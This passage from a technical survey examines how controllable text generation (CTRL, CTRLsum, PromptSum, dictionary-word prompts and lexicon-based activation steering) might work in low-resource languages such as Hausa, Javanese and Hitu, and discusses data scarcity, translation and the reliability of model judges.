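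Four passes over the Hausa corpus come to 610 million tokens. Korbak and colleagues gave their small models about 27 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 610 million tokens would suit a model of about 23 million parameters, a seventieth of CTRL's size. A model that small would write much less fluently than CTRL.

A model can still learn a lot of grammar from a small corpus. HPLT v2 has only two thirds as much Faroese as Hausa. When Oepen and colleagues trained a model on the Faroese text in the newer HPLT release, it chose the grammatical sentence over the ungrammatical one in 95.7% of 232 pairs. But choosing between two sentences is much easier than writing an article, which also requires knowledge of the subject.

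### Enough text under each code

CTRL has more than 50 codes, so 30 billion words average about 600 million per code, four times the entire Hausa corpus. Dividing the Hausa corpus equally among 50 codes would give each about three million words.

Real sources are never equal in size. Suppose that the second-largest has half as much text as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. With $W$ words in total, the code in position $k$ gets

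$$W_k = \frac{W}{k\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50})} \approx \frac{W}{4.5\,k}.$$

| Position by size | Words | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 33.9 million | 70,200 |
| 10th | 3.4 million | 7,000 |
| 25th | 1.4 million | 2,800 |
| 50th | 0.7 million | 1,400 |

If the smallest source were a review site whose reviews were each rated from one to five, an equal split would leave 280 documents per rating.

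All the text trains the same parameters, so the model doesn't have to relearn Hausa for each code. It only has to learn how each code's documents differ from the rest. But the smallest code would account for 0.4% of the loss, so the model could ignore it with little effect on the total. With so few documents, the model might also associate the code with particular people and events instead of a general style. Repeating those documents during training would strengthen the code's effect but encourage memorisation. Merging small codes would be safer but would give users fewer codes to choose from.

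Adjovi and colleagues counted 1.5 million words of news on Hausa websites, 622,000 of encyclopedia articles, 320,000 of educational text and 105,000 of religious text. If each word is one token, the religious text fills about 410 of CTRL's 256-token sequences. CTRL trained on 819 million sequences in total, many of them repeats.

CTRL took many of its codes from Reddit, which has no obvious counterpart in Hausa. Adjovi and colleagues list a collection of 230 million tokens from the Nigerian forum Nairaland, but most discussion there is in English.

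Some languages have little variety in their text to label. In HPLT 3.0, practically all the documents in Bemba, a language of Zambia, come from biblical websites. A developer could still write a list of topic words, which requires no labelled text. Two experiments in 2026 tried word lists in low-resource languages.

### Pairs for keyword control

Training CTRLsum's summariser on news took about four and a half passes through the English pairs. Training on as many examples in Hausa, counting repeats, would take 241 passes through the Hausa pairs. Four and a half passes would take only about 370 training steps, compared with 20,000 in English. Scaling down the rough upper limit of 11 GPU-hours for the English summariser and tagger gives about 12 GPU-minutes for the Hausa versions. Computation is therefore no obstacle, but the model would have far fewer examples for learning to follow keywords.

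Each BBC pair also contributes fewer keywords, which CTRLsum takes from the words that the summary shares with the article. The BBC's summaries are one or two sentences long, while those in CNN/DailyMail average 55 words. In XL-Sum's English pairs, 32% of the words in the summaries don't appear in the article, compared with 13% in CNN/DailyMail. Hasan and colleagues measured this in ten languages, not including Hausa, and the figures ranged from 30% to 50%.

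Hausa grammar could reduce the number further. The word for "book" is *littafi* and a common plural is *littattafai*, so software that looks for identical words would not match them. The software would need a program that reduces words to a common form and a list of Hausa stop words.

Hasan and colleagues had people check about 250 pairs of BBC articles and their summaries in each of the ten languages. Roughly a third of the summaries contained information that a reader could not infer from the article. Most of these additions were small, such as a person's first name or the full form of an abbreviation, but they could teach a model to add facts that the article doesn't support.

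### A model, a tokenizer and a way to check the result

Hausa has rough equivalents of BART-large and BERT-large, the two models behind CTRLsum. Adjovi and colleagues list AfriTeVa V2, a translation and summarization model whose smaller version has 428 million parameters, slightly more than BART-large. They also list AfriBERTa, which has up to 126 million parameters and could be fine-tuned as the tagger. Google's mT5, pretrained on 101 languages, is another option.

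The tokenizer affects how much of an article fits into the model, because splitting Hausa words into more pieces uses more tokens. Hasan and colleagues cut articles off at 512 tokens when they fine-tuned mT5. That limit holds about 390 words at 1.3 tokens per word, but only 205 at 2.5. In a more severe case, Oepen and colleagues could not test one multilingual model on Armenian and Georgian because its tokenizer produced so many tokens that the computer ran out of memory.

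A developer also needs to measure whether the control works. Hausa datasets exist for training classifiers of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, and another contains headlines sorted into five topics. A further dataset marks names, which would help test requests for a person or place. However, a classifier trained on tweets may be unreliable for news articles. Even in English, the classifiers Lorandi and Belz used gave quite different results for the same texts. An attribute such as formality would probably need new labels from Hausa speakers.

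ROUGE scores are hard to compare between languages. Hasan and colleagues found no reliable program for reducing Amharic and Azerbaijani words to a common form, which may have lowered the scores in those languages. Their model for Japanese, which has no spaces between words, scored 47.17 on ROUGE-1, and they suspect that the software inflated this score by splitting the text into very small units. A Hausa score could help compare two Hausa systems, but not judge whether Hausa summaries are as good as English ones.

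### Learning from other languages

The usual methods for dealing with scarce data are training on several languages, generating synthetic text, translating text and writing better prompts. McGiff and Nikolov (2025) reviewed 54 studies of such methods in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages*. Only 28 present and compare results for a method, and the studies measure success inconsistently.

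The evidence also comes mostly from languages with much more text than Hausa. Bengali, the most common language in the review, has 35 times as much text as Hausa in HPLT v2. Turkish, one of the next most common, has 456 times as much, and researchers disagree about whether it is a low-resource language. A method that works in Turkish may depend on having more text than Hausa has. Adjovi and colleagues add that researchers have done little to test synthetic data on Hausa.

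Multilingual training gave encouraging results. Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on all 44 languages together and compared it with versions fine-tuned on one language each. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

| Language | Fine-tuned on that language | Fine-tuned on all 44 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 15.33 | 17.49 | 2.16 |
| Azerbaijani | 16.79 | 19.29 | 2.50 |
| Bengali | 25.33 | 28.32 | 2.99 |
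| Japanese | 44.55 | 47.17 | 2.62 |
| Swahili | 34.29 | 38.18 | 3.89 |

Even the versions fine-tuned on one language benefited from mT5's multilingual pretraining. Training on all 44 languages took four days on eight GPUs (768 GPU-hours), whereas each of the other versions was trained on a single GPU, so some of the gain from training on all 44 may come from longer training.

To keep English from dominating, Hasan and colleagues made the chance of drawing a language proportional to the square root of its number of pairs. English has 48 times as many pairs as Hausa, but it appears only about seven times as often. Over the whole run, each Hausa pair would appear about 24 times and each English pair three times. Repeating the data of small languages in this way carries some risk of memorisation.

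A multilingual model usually shares its capacity among many languages. Oepen and colleagues trained a separate model for Swahili but none for Hausa, which has a fifth as much text in HPLT v2. After fine-tuning, the Swahili model scored 89.2 at recognising names, compared with 79.8 for the multilingual mT5-base.

None of these experiments involved control. A developer could fine-tune mT5 to follow keywords on English pairs and then give it Hausa articles with Hausa keywords. The model might have learned a general rule, to write about whatever words come first, which would work in any language it knows. But it might answer in English, the only language it was trained to write summaries in. Adding the 5,313 Hausa pairs to the training data should make this less likely.

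CTRL generated a German text about losing weight from the code for an English forum on that subject. This single sample is the only example suggesting that a control code's subject can carry over to another language, and CTRL had been trained on a lot of German.

The tagger may be easier to transfer because it only has to label words. Adjovi and colleagues report that XLM-R, a multilingual model, reached an F1 score of 71.2 at finding names in Fongbe after fine-tuning on 1,000 sentences. Choosing keywords is a similar task, and Hausa has far more text than Fongbe.

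### Translating the training data

English has enough text for any of these recipes, so a developer could translate English training data into Hausa. Translating CNN/DailyMail's training pairs would provide as many examples as CTRLsum had. The English pairs contain about 242 million words, considerably more than all the Hausa in HPLT v2. A model trained on the translations would learn to write Hausa summaries mainly from machine-translated text, including any unnatural phrasing in it.

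Translation could also weaken the link between keywords and summaries. If the translation program translates an English word one way in the article and another way in the summary, the software that looks for shared words will miss it. Finding the keywords in English and marking them in both texts before translating would be safer, though the translation program might lose some of the marks.

A translation program's quality depends heavily on how many translated sentences it learned from. Oepen and colleagues measured this with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

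| Translating from English into | Sentence pairs for training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 68.8 million | 45.5 |
| Maltese | 2.4 million | 39.1 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 0.2 million | 9.6 |

Danish and Nynorsk are closely related, so the difference in their scores probably comes more from the data than from the languages. Adjovi and colleagues report a little over 50,000 Hausa-English sentence pairs, a quarter of the number for Nynorsk. A large multilingual chatbot might do better than a program trained on so few pairs, because the chatbot also learns from ordinary Hausa text.

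Translated text also keeps the subject matter of the original. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes a search for translated news in Hausa that found 5,898 sentences from Iran. The researchers had another 2,767 sentences translated to cover more West African news. A model trained on translated American and British articles would be good at summarising American politics, but might do badly with Nigerian names and institutions.

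### Scarce labels are easier to deal with than scarce text

Documents with the right labels can be scarce in English too. Ravaut and colleagues simulated this shortage by fine-tuning PromptSum and CTRLsum on only 100 article-summary pairs. For each of 100 test documents, they then requested a summary that mentioned certain names from the document, and counted how often the summary included all of them.

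| Documents | Names requested | CTRLsum | PromptSum without its extra pretraining | PromptSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail news | 1 | 52.0% | 25.8% | 89.1% |
| CNN/DailyMail news | 5 | 5.9% | 3.4% | 41.3% |
| BBC news in English | 1 | 21.0% | 23.4% | 77.6% |
| BBC news in English | 5 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 17.2% |
| Everyday conversations | 1 | 60.3% | 47.7% | 75.1% |
| US Congressional bills | 1 | 35.6% | 38.3% | 53.2% |

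Trained on 100 pairs, PromptSum followed a request for one name more than half the time in each of the four collections. Its ordinary summaries were also nearly as good as those it produced after full training. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 37.33 on ROUGE-1 with 100 pairs and 40.06 with all 287,113.

Most of this success comes from the extra pretraining stage, which used 13 million English news documents. It trained the model to find the names in a document's most important sentences and to produce those sentences. Software prepared both tasks automatically, so the stage required a lot of text but no labels.

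PromptSum then fine-tunes only a tiny share of its parameters, which researchers often recommend when examples are scarce. The results give little support for doing this without suitable pretraining. On BBC news with 100 pairs, PromptSum scored 41.54 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.07 for the summariser PEGASUS with all its parameters fine-tuned. Without the extra pretraining stage, PromptSum scored 28.99.

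More training pairs don't always make up for skipping the extra pretraining. With all 14,732 pairs of conversations and summaries, PromptSum scored 46.72 with the extra pretraining and 33.51 without it. Hausa has about a third as many pairs, though they use news articles, which may be easier to summarize than conversations.

Training on so few pairs also led to invented names. PromptSum generates a list of names to mention before it writes the summary, and for 63.7% of the BBC articles the list included at least one name that was not in the article. When Ravaut and colleagues removed those names from the lists, the share of invented names in the summaries fell from 73.7% to 59.6% on the BBC articles and from 11.2% to 2.7% on CNN/DailyMail. A Hausa system trained on BBC summaries could have the same problem, so its users would need to check names against the article.

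Hausa already has 53 times as many training pairs as PromptSum used in this test, but it has too little text for the pretraining. The extra pretraining stage used 13 million English documents, 41 times as many as HPLT v2 has in Hausa, and went through them about eight times. A stage of the same length in Hausa would go through the available documents more than 300 times.

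## Control from word lists in low-resource languages: two experiments of 2026

Many languages with too little text for pretraining do have a dictionary. About 70% of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a published dictionary or word list, while only about 4% have any text in Wikipedia or Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two experiments in late 2026 used word lists to control trained models in such languages without further training. One put dictionary words into the prompt, and the other turned lists of positive and negative words into a vector for activation steering. The dictionary words helped most where a model knew little of the language, but steering worked well only where the model could already write the language.

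### A prompt with 300 dictionary words

Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, tested Vietnamese and five languages of Indonesia. A language with many speakers can still be hard for a model. *LoraxBench* (2025) gives 91 million speakers for Javanese, 8 million for Minangkabau and 3.7 million for Acehnese. The fourth local language, Hitu, comes from the Maluku Islands. The researchers think the models' pretraining data contained no Hitu, but they can't check because the developers don't publish that data.

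For each text, the software picks a topic at random, such as food or travel, and draws 300 words from the dictionary. Thirty come from the 500 most common words, so that the model has words like "and" and "go". The other 270 come from the quarter of the remaining words whose meanings are closest to the topic, because unrelated rare words are hard to combine into a sensible text. In both groups, more common words are more likely to be drawn. Most of these languages have no reliable word counts, so the software uses the frequency of each word's English translation in Google Books.

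Hitu's dictionary is too small for these settings. It has 1,347 entries, so a quarter of its less common words is at most 212. A Hitu prompt therefore can't have contained 270 different topical words.

The researchers compared three prompts:

- The plain prompt names the language, a topic and a length.
- The second prompt has three examples by a native speaker and no topic.
- The third adds the 300 words to the examples, each with its part of speech, its English meaning and, where available, a sentence that uses it.

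The third prompt therefore contains much more of the language than a bare list would, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the sentences that come with them.

Three inexpensive commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote the texts. Two speakers of each language rated 810 texts for fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced them. The researchers also tried two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but dropped them because their texts were much less fluent.

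### Results in six languages

The off-target rate below is the share of words in a text that don't appear in the language's dictionary. Each cell gives the results for the plain prompt, the prompt with examples, and the prompt with examples and words.

| Language | Off-target words | Fluency, five-word sentences | Fluency, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.8%, 1.8%, 1.4% | 4.99, 4.99, 4.97 | 4.76, 4.99, 4.81 |
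| Vietnamese | 1.5%, 0.4%, 0.1% | 4.67, 4.86, 4.54 | 4.72, 4.52, 3.54 |
| Javanese | 25.2%, 20.0%, 9.0% | 3.96, 4.27, 3.74 | 4.39, 4.23, 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 37.0%, 22.1%, 6.4% | 3.50, 3.89, 4.32 | 3.42, 3.58, 3.92 |
| Acehnese | 41.3%, 31.5%, 6.4% | 3.07, 3.64, 4.34 | 2.63, 2.74, 3.44 |
| Hitu | 83.6%, 60.9%, 6.0% | 1.79, 2.28, 3.39 | 1.61, 2.12, 2.83 |

The word list improved fluency in Minangkabau, Acehnese and Hitu at every length, and it helped Hitu most. Hitu paragraphs still scored only 2.83 on the raters' scale, where 3 means that the text is clear but has some errors or awkward phrases, and 2 means that frequent errors make it hard to read. A dictionary gives a model words but little information about how to join them, which matters more in a longer text.

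These are averages over three models that differ greatly in how well they write the languages without help. In 15-word Minangkabau sentences, the word list raised Claude Haiku's fluency from 2.08 to 3.37 but lowered Gemini's from 4.87 to 4.55. Gemini could already write Minangkabau well, so it had little to gain from the list.

### Why a list can make a text worse

A model that has rarely seen a word gives it almost no probability, even where the word would fit well. If the prompt includes the word and its meaning, the model can copy it. Even without a list, a model that knows the language gives high probability to the natural word, and a list of mostly less common words can push it towards a less natural one.

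Sinanta and colleagues asked the raters what had gone wrong in Vietnamese and Javanese. The Vietnamese dictionary contained correct words that few people use in daily life and lacked more familiar ones. The Javanese dictionary mainly covers the speech of Yogyakarta, but the annotator spoke the Arekan dialect. Javanese also has a polite style, Krama, which not every speaker understands, according to *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022). The raters' explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with a better dictionary.

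The borrowed English frequencies may have added to the problem. If a language has an everyday word and a literary word for "eat", both receive the frequency of "eat", so the software is equally likely to choose either.

A small dictionary can also help in training. *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for Limbum, a language of Cameroon, that was trained on the New Testament and 1,166 dictionary entries. Removing the entries from training lowered the system's score on biblical sentences by only half a point out of 100, but its score on other dictionary entries fell from 25.5 to 15.3 because the Bible lacks many everyday words.

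### Scores that depend on the dictionary

The off-target rate has a weakness because the dictionary that supplies the prompt also decides which words count. A model could copy five random words from the list and score a perfect 0%. The second automatic measure, lexical diversity, has the same problem, since it is the share of word sequences in the output that are distinct and consist entirely of dictionary words. The word-list prompt did best on both measures in all six languages, including the two where speakers preferred the other prompts.

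The dictionary check can also reject good words and accept foreign ones. With the plain prompt, a quarter of the words in the Javanese texts counted as off-target, yet speakers rated the paragraphs 4.39, so many of those words were probably good Javanese. *Towards Computational Linguistics in Minangkabau Language* (2020) found that 54.9% of the words in a Minangkabau-Indonesian dictionary are the same in both languages, so a text in plain Indonesian could pass as partly Minangkabau. Claude Haiku's answers to the plain Hitu prompt had the lowest possible fluency score, and in the published samples it apologised in English for not knowing the language. About 12% of the words in its answers still matched the dictionary.

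The speakers' ratings are better evidence, but they cover only fluency. The models had instructions to use the listed words where they fitted, but nobody counted how many they used or checked whether the texts kept to the topic, whereas CTRLsum's tests measured how often a requested name appeared. This experiment shows that a word list can help a model write a language, but not how well the list controls the topic.

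### Answers in the wrong language

A model asked to write in Minangkabau may drift into Indonesian or answer in English. Researchers call this language confusion, which *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) defines as answering in a language other than the one requested. On a common test with 15 languages, GPT-4o answers in the right language 96% to 98% of the time, but smaller languages are harder.

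Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, gave five recent models short writing, translation and programming tasks in about 200 languages. The models were free to refuse, but usually answered more than 94% of requests, even in languages where they did badly. In longer texts, the models differed most in the languages with the least data. Asking a model which languages it knows is little help. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on how the question was worded. Compared with these responses, Claude Haiku's apology in Hitu was a fairly good answer, although it scored as a complete failure.

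Developers can train a model to stay in the requested language, but this has its own data problem. *TLPO* (2026) describes one such method, tested on Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, all of which have plenty of text.

Letting the models reason before answering had a small and uneven effect in the word-list experiment. Sinanta and colleagues averaged the results for Hitu, Minangkabau and Acehnese over all three prompts. Reasoning lowered Gemini's off-target rate from 29.4% to 23.3% and GPT's from 34.7% to 32.2%, but Claude's rose from 37.8% to 39.4%. It made the most difference when a model had examples but no word list. For Gemini in Hitu, the off-target rate fell from 64.2% to 43.3% with examples alone, but only from 5.0% to 3.9% with the word list. The speakers rated only texts written with reasoning, so the effect of reasoning on fluency is unknown.

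### From word lists to a steering vector

The second experiment changes the model's internal states rather than the prompt. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) uses three small models that had only been pretrained: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Subtracting the model's average internal state for negative words from its average for positive words gives a direction from negative to positive. Moving the model's state in that direction as it writes should make the text more positive.

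The words come from the NRC-VAD lexicon, in which people rated English words from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Laurent and colleagues kept words above 0.8 for the positive list $L^+$ and words below 0.2 for the negative list $L^-$. They combined the lexicon's versions in 11 languages, from English to Sundanese, into one pooled pair of lists. Many words consist of several tokens, so the software first averages the states $h$ of a word's tokens:

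$$\phi(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\ell|} \sum_{j=1}^{|\ell|} h(t_j).$$

Here $\ell$ is a word, $|\ell|$ is its number of tokens and $t_j$ is its $j$-th token. The steering vector for a layer is

$$v = \frac{1}{|L^+|} \sum_{\ell \in L^+} \phi(\ell) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L^-|} \sum_{\ell \in L^-} \phi(\ell).$$

At each step, the software changes the state of the latest token to

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To get negative text, it subtracts the vector instead.

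Adding the full vector produced gibberish even at low strength. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers to tell positive words from negative ones, and changed only the numbers in the state that helped the classifiers do this. In a test on 100 Hausa texts from Gemma, this method succeeded in 56%. Changing as many randomly chosen numbers in the same layers succeeded in 16%.

Steering can carry over between languages because the vectors for different languages often point in similar directions. In Gemma, the vectors from the English and Javanese lists have a cosine similarity of 0.98. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that directions for figurative language also partly transfer. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used one vector per language to improve results when the examples were in English but the question was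 in another language.

### The right sentiment in the right language

Each model continued 1,000 neutral openings per language, such as "He turned on the computer", once with positive steering and once with negative. A continuation counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 classified it as having the requested sentiment and GlotLID, a language identifier, identified it as being in the same language as the opening, so neutral continuations counted as failures.

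The table gives the success rate with the pooled lists. The number in brackets is the difference, in percentage points, from the success rate with a vector built from the English list alone.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3% (−0.7) | 45.1% (+0.6) | 65.8% (−0.6) |
| German | 90.5% (−0.2) | 46.1% (+0.7) | 53.4% (−0.4) |
| Chinese | 86.2% (−0.6) | 48.0% (−5.4) | 33.1% (−1.2) |
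| Japanese | 76.8% (−3.4) | 23.5% (−0.4) | 18.9% (−1.9) |
| Indonesian | 82.0% (−0.3) | 46.8% (+3.9) | 37.0% (−1.6) |
| Icelandic | 66.8% (+4.5) | 10.9% (−1.2) | 23.1% (+3.1) |
| Estonian | 77.8% (−0.2) | 23.5% (+4.3) | 25.4% (+3.3) |
| Basque | 60.7% (+6.0) | 12.2% (+3.0) | 20.4% (+0.8) |
| Hausa | 58.9% (+4.3) | 2.1% (+0.3) | 9.6% (+0.3) |
| Javanese | 37.9% (+0.1) | 9.8% (−0.4) | 4.2% (−0.5) |
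| Sundanese | 27.2% (+1.6) | 5.7% (+1.0) | 5.9% (−1.6) |

Gemma scored low in Sundanese mostly because it often failed to stay in the language. It got the sentiment right at similar rates in all three languages (64.4% of Hausa texts, 62.7% of Javanese and 63.7% of Sundanese), but it stayed in Hausa 90.1% of the time, in Javanese 64.5% and in Sundanese only 46.1%. These rates are all for steered text, so they don't show how much of the language confusion came from steering. The language identifier may also have mislabeled some texts, since *One Country, 700+ Languages* found that such software does better on some Javanese dialects and styles than on others.

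Qwen failed in Hausa for the opposite reason, staying in the language 60.9% of the time but producing the right sentiment in only 4.9% of texts. Its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 119 supported languages, including Javanese and Sundanese but not Hausa. The model's success rates in Javanese and Sundanese were still below 10%. The newer Qwen 3.5 supports 201 languages, according to Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*, so it might do better.

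### When the vector is too large

Steering at high strength can make the text incoherent. In examples with Javanese openings, Qwen repeated the syllable "Dak" and Llama alternated between "I" and "Not". Laurent and colleagues call this linguistic collapse and attribute it to the size of the vectors.

In Gemma, the vector from the pooled lists is about 5,000 long, while one built from the Javanese list alone is about 2,000 long. The Javanese vector runs from the average negative word to the average positive word. If a neutral text is halfway between them, it has to move 1,000 to reach the average positive word. Adding the full pooled vector moves it 5,000, which is 4,000 too far and probably into a region that training didn't cover. In English, positive and negative words are further apart, so adding the same vector does less harm.

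This simplified picture fits the results but doesn't fully explain them. The software changes only selected numbers, and in Gemma that part of the vector has a length of at most about 500. The researchers also didn't steer with the Javanese vector to see whether a shorter vector would prevent the collapse.

The vector from the English list is longer than the pooled one and caused collapse more often. Laurent and colleagues suggest that pooling shortens the vector partly because the languages' directions differ. But the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the average of two equally long vectors would be only about 0.5% shorter than either. The pooled vector is probably shorter mainly because it mixes the long English vector with shorter ones.

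The researchers used one strength per model for each kind of list in this experiment. As a remedy, they recommend choosing the strength separately for each language in future work.

### Do lists in 11 languages beat an English list?

Laurent and colleagues conclude that pooled lists do better than English ones in medium- and low-resource languages. Their results support this for some medium-resource languages, but much less for the smallest languages.

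The pooled lists did better in 16 of the table's 33 comparisons. For the seven languages from Indonesian to Sundanese, they did better in 14 of 21, with an average gain of 1.5 points over all 21. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. By an ordinary significance test, with 2,000 texts for each success rate, eight gains and three losses are significant, though one of the losses is borderline. Seven of the eight gains are in Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque, and the only one in a low-resource language is Gemma's in Hausa.

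Even that gain is partly due to the vector's length. Shortening the English vector to the length of the pooled one and using it in the same layers raised its success rate in Hausa from 54.6% to 56.5%, compared with 58.9% for the pooled lists. The remaining 2.4-point difference in overall success was not statistically significant, but the difference in sentiment alone was.

The tuning may also have put the English vector at a slight disadvantage. It did best at a strength of 0.5, the lowest of the three the researchers tried (0.5, 0.75 and 1), so an even lower strength might have suited it better.

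The experiment lacks two other useful comparisons. The researchers didn't steer Hausa text with a vector built from the Hausa list alone, so the results don't show whether a developer should pool languages or use only the target language. They also didn't test a vector built from labelled sentences, the usual method. They chose word lists because labelled sentences are scarce in small languages, but *NusaX* (2022) provides sentences labelled for sentiment in both Javanese and Sundanese, and Hausa has such data too.

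To make the word lists, software translated the English lexicon into the other languages, and each translation kept the English word's score. If Javanese speakers find a word less positive than English speakers find its English equivalent, the list doesn't reflect the difference. Laurent and colleagues warn that their vectors may impose an English idea of what is positive. Pooling 11 translations can't correct this, because they all have the same scores.

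### Judges that overrate small languages

GPT-4.1 classified each steered text as positive, negative or neutral. Laurent and colleagues checked 150 of these labels in English and 150 in Javanese. A person agreed with 96.7% of the English labels, and a native speaker agreed with 78% of the Javanese ones. Of the 50 Javanese texts labelled positive, the native speaker considered seven neutral and seven negative. The researchers did not do this check for Hausa or Sundanese.

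Sinanta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the fluency of texts that speakers had already rated. They show how much worse a language model can be at judging fluency in smaller languages.

| Language | Rank correlation with speakers | Average error of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Vietnamese | 0.39 | +0.40 |
| Javanese | 0.34 | +0.44 |
| Minangkabau | 0.47 | +0.60 |
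| Acehnese | 0.69 | +0.58 |
| Hitu | 0.15 | +1.19 |

In Hitu, the judge's scores were more than a point too high on a five-point scale, and they barely distinguished better texts from worse ones. The low correlation in Indonesian matters less, because speakers gave nearly every text close to 5 and there was little to rank.

A judge can notice some kinds of error and miss others. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a language of Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for whether the text was good Bashkir, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. On that second question, the judges preferred a basic GPT-2 model to a much larger Russian model, while the speakers preferred the larger model.

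Researchers often don't check model judges against people or reference answers in the languages where that check is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three made such a comparison in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, so the papers offer no direct evidence about judges in Hausa.

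Gemma's 58.9% in Hausa is therefore less certain than its 94.3% in English. The gap between Gemma and Qwen in Hausa is too large to come from the judge's errors, but a difference of two or three points between word lists could easily come from them.

### What a word list can't replace

Neither method requires pretraining or a large labelled corpus. For the prompts, one native speaker per language wrote 40 sentences and five paragraphs, and the researchers used existing dictionaries. Steering required a translated word list, a model whose internal states the researchers could change, and about 16 GB of graphics memory.

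Both methods depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Gemma and Qwen are about the same size and received the same word lists, yet their success rates in Hausa were 58.9% and 2.1%. Qwen is harder to steer in general, but that explains only part of the gap, because Gemma's success rate in Hausa was about 62% of its rate in English, while Qwen's was less than 5%. A vector can only strengthen a distinction that the model already makes, and the model must then produce Hausa words that express it.

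Unlike a vector, a prompt can supply missing words, but every request has to include them again. If each dictionary entry takes 20 tokens, a list of 300 entries adds 6,000 tokens to a request that may produce a five-word sentence, whereas a control code in CTRL adds one token.

Sinanta and colleagues hope that developers can use the generated text to train models in these languages. At 25 words per paragraph, generating a million words would take 40,000 requests and 240 million tokens of word lists. The text would also become more repetitive. In a test with Minangkabau, sentences from all three prompts became less diverse as their number grew from 100 to 1,000, although those from the word-list prompt remained the most diverse. The researchers haven't yet trained a model on such text, and in Hitu the training text would be paragraphs that native speakers rated below 3 out of 5.
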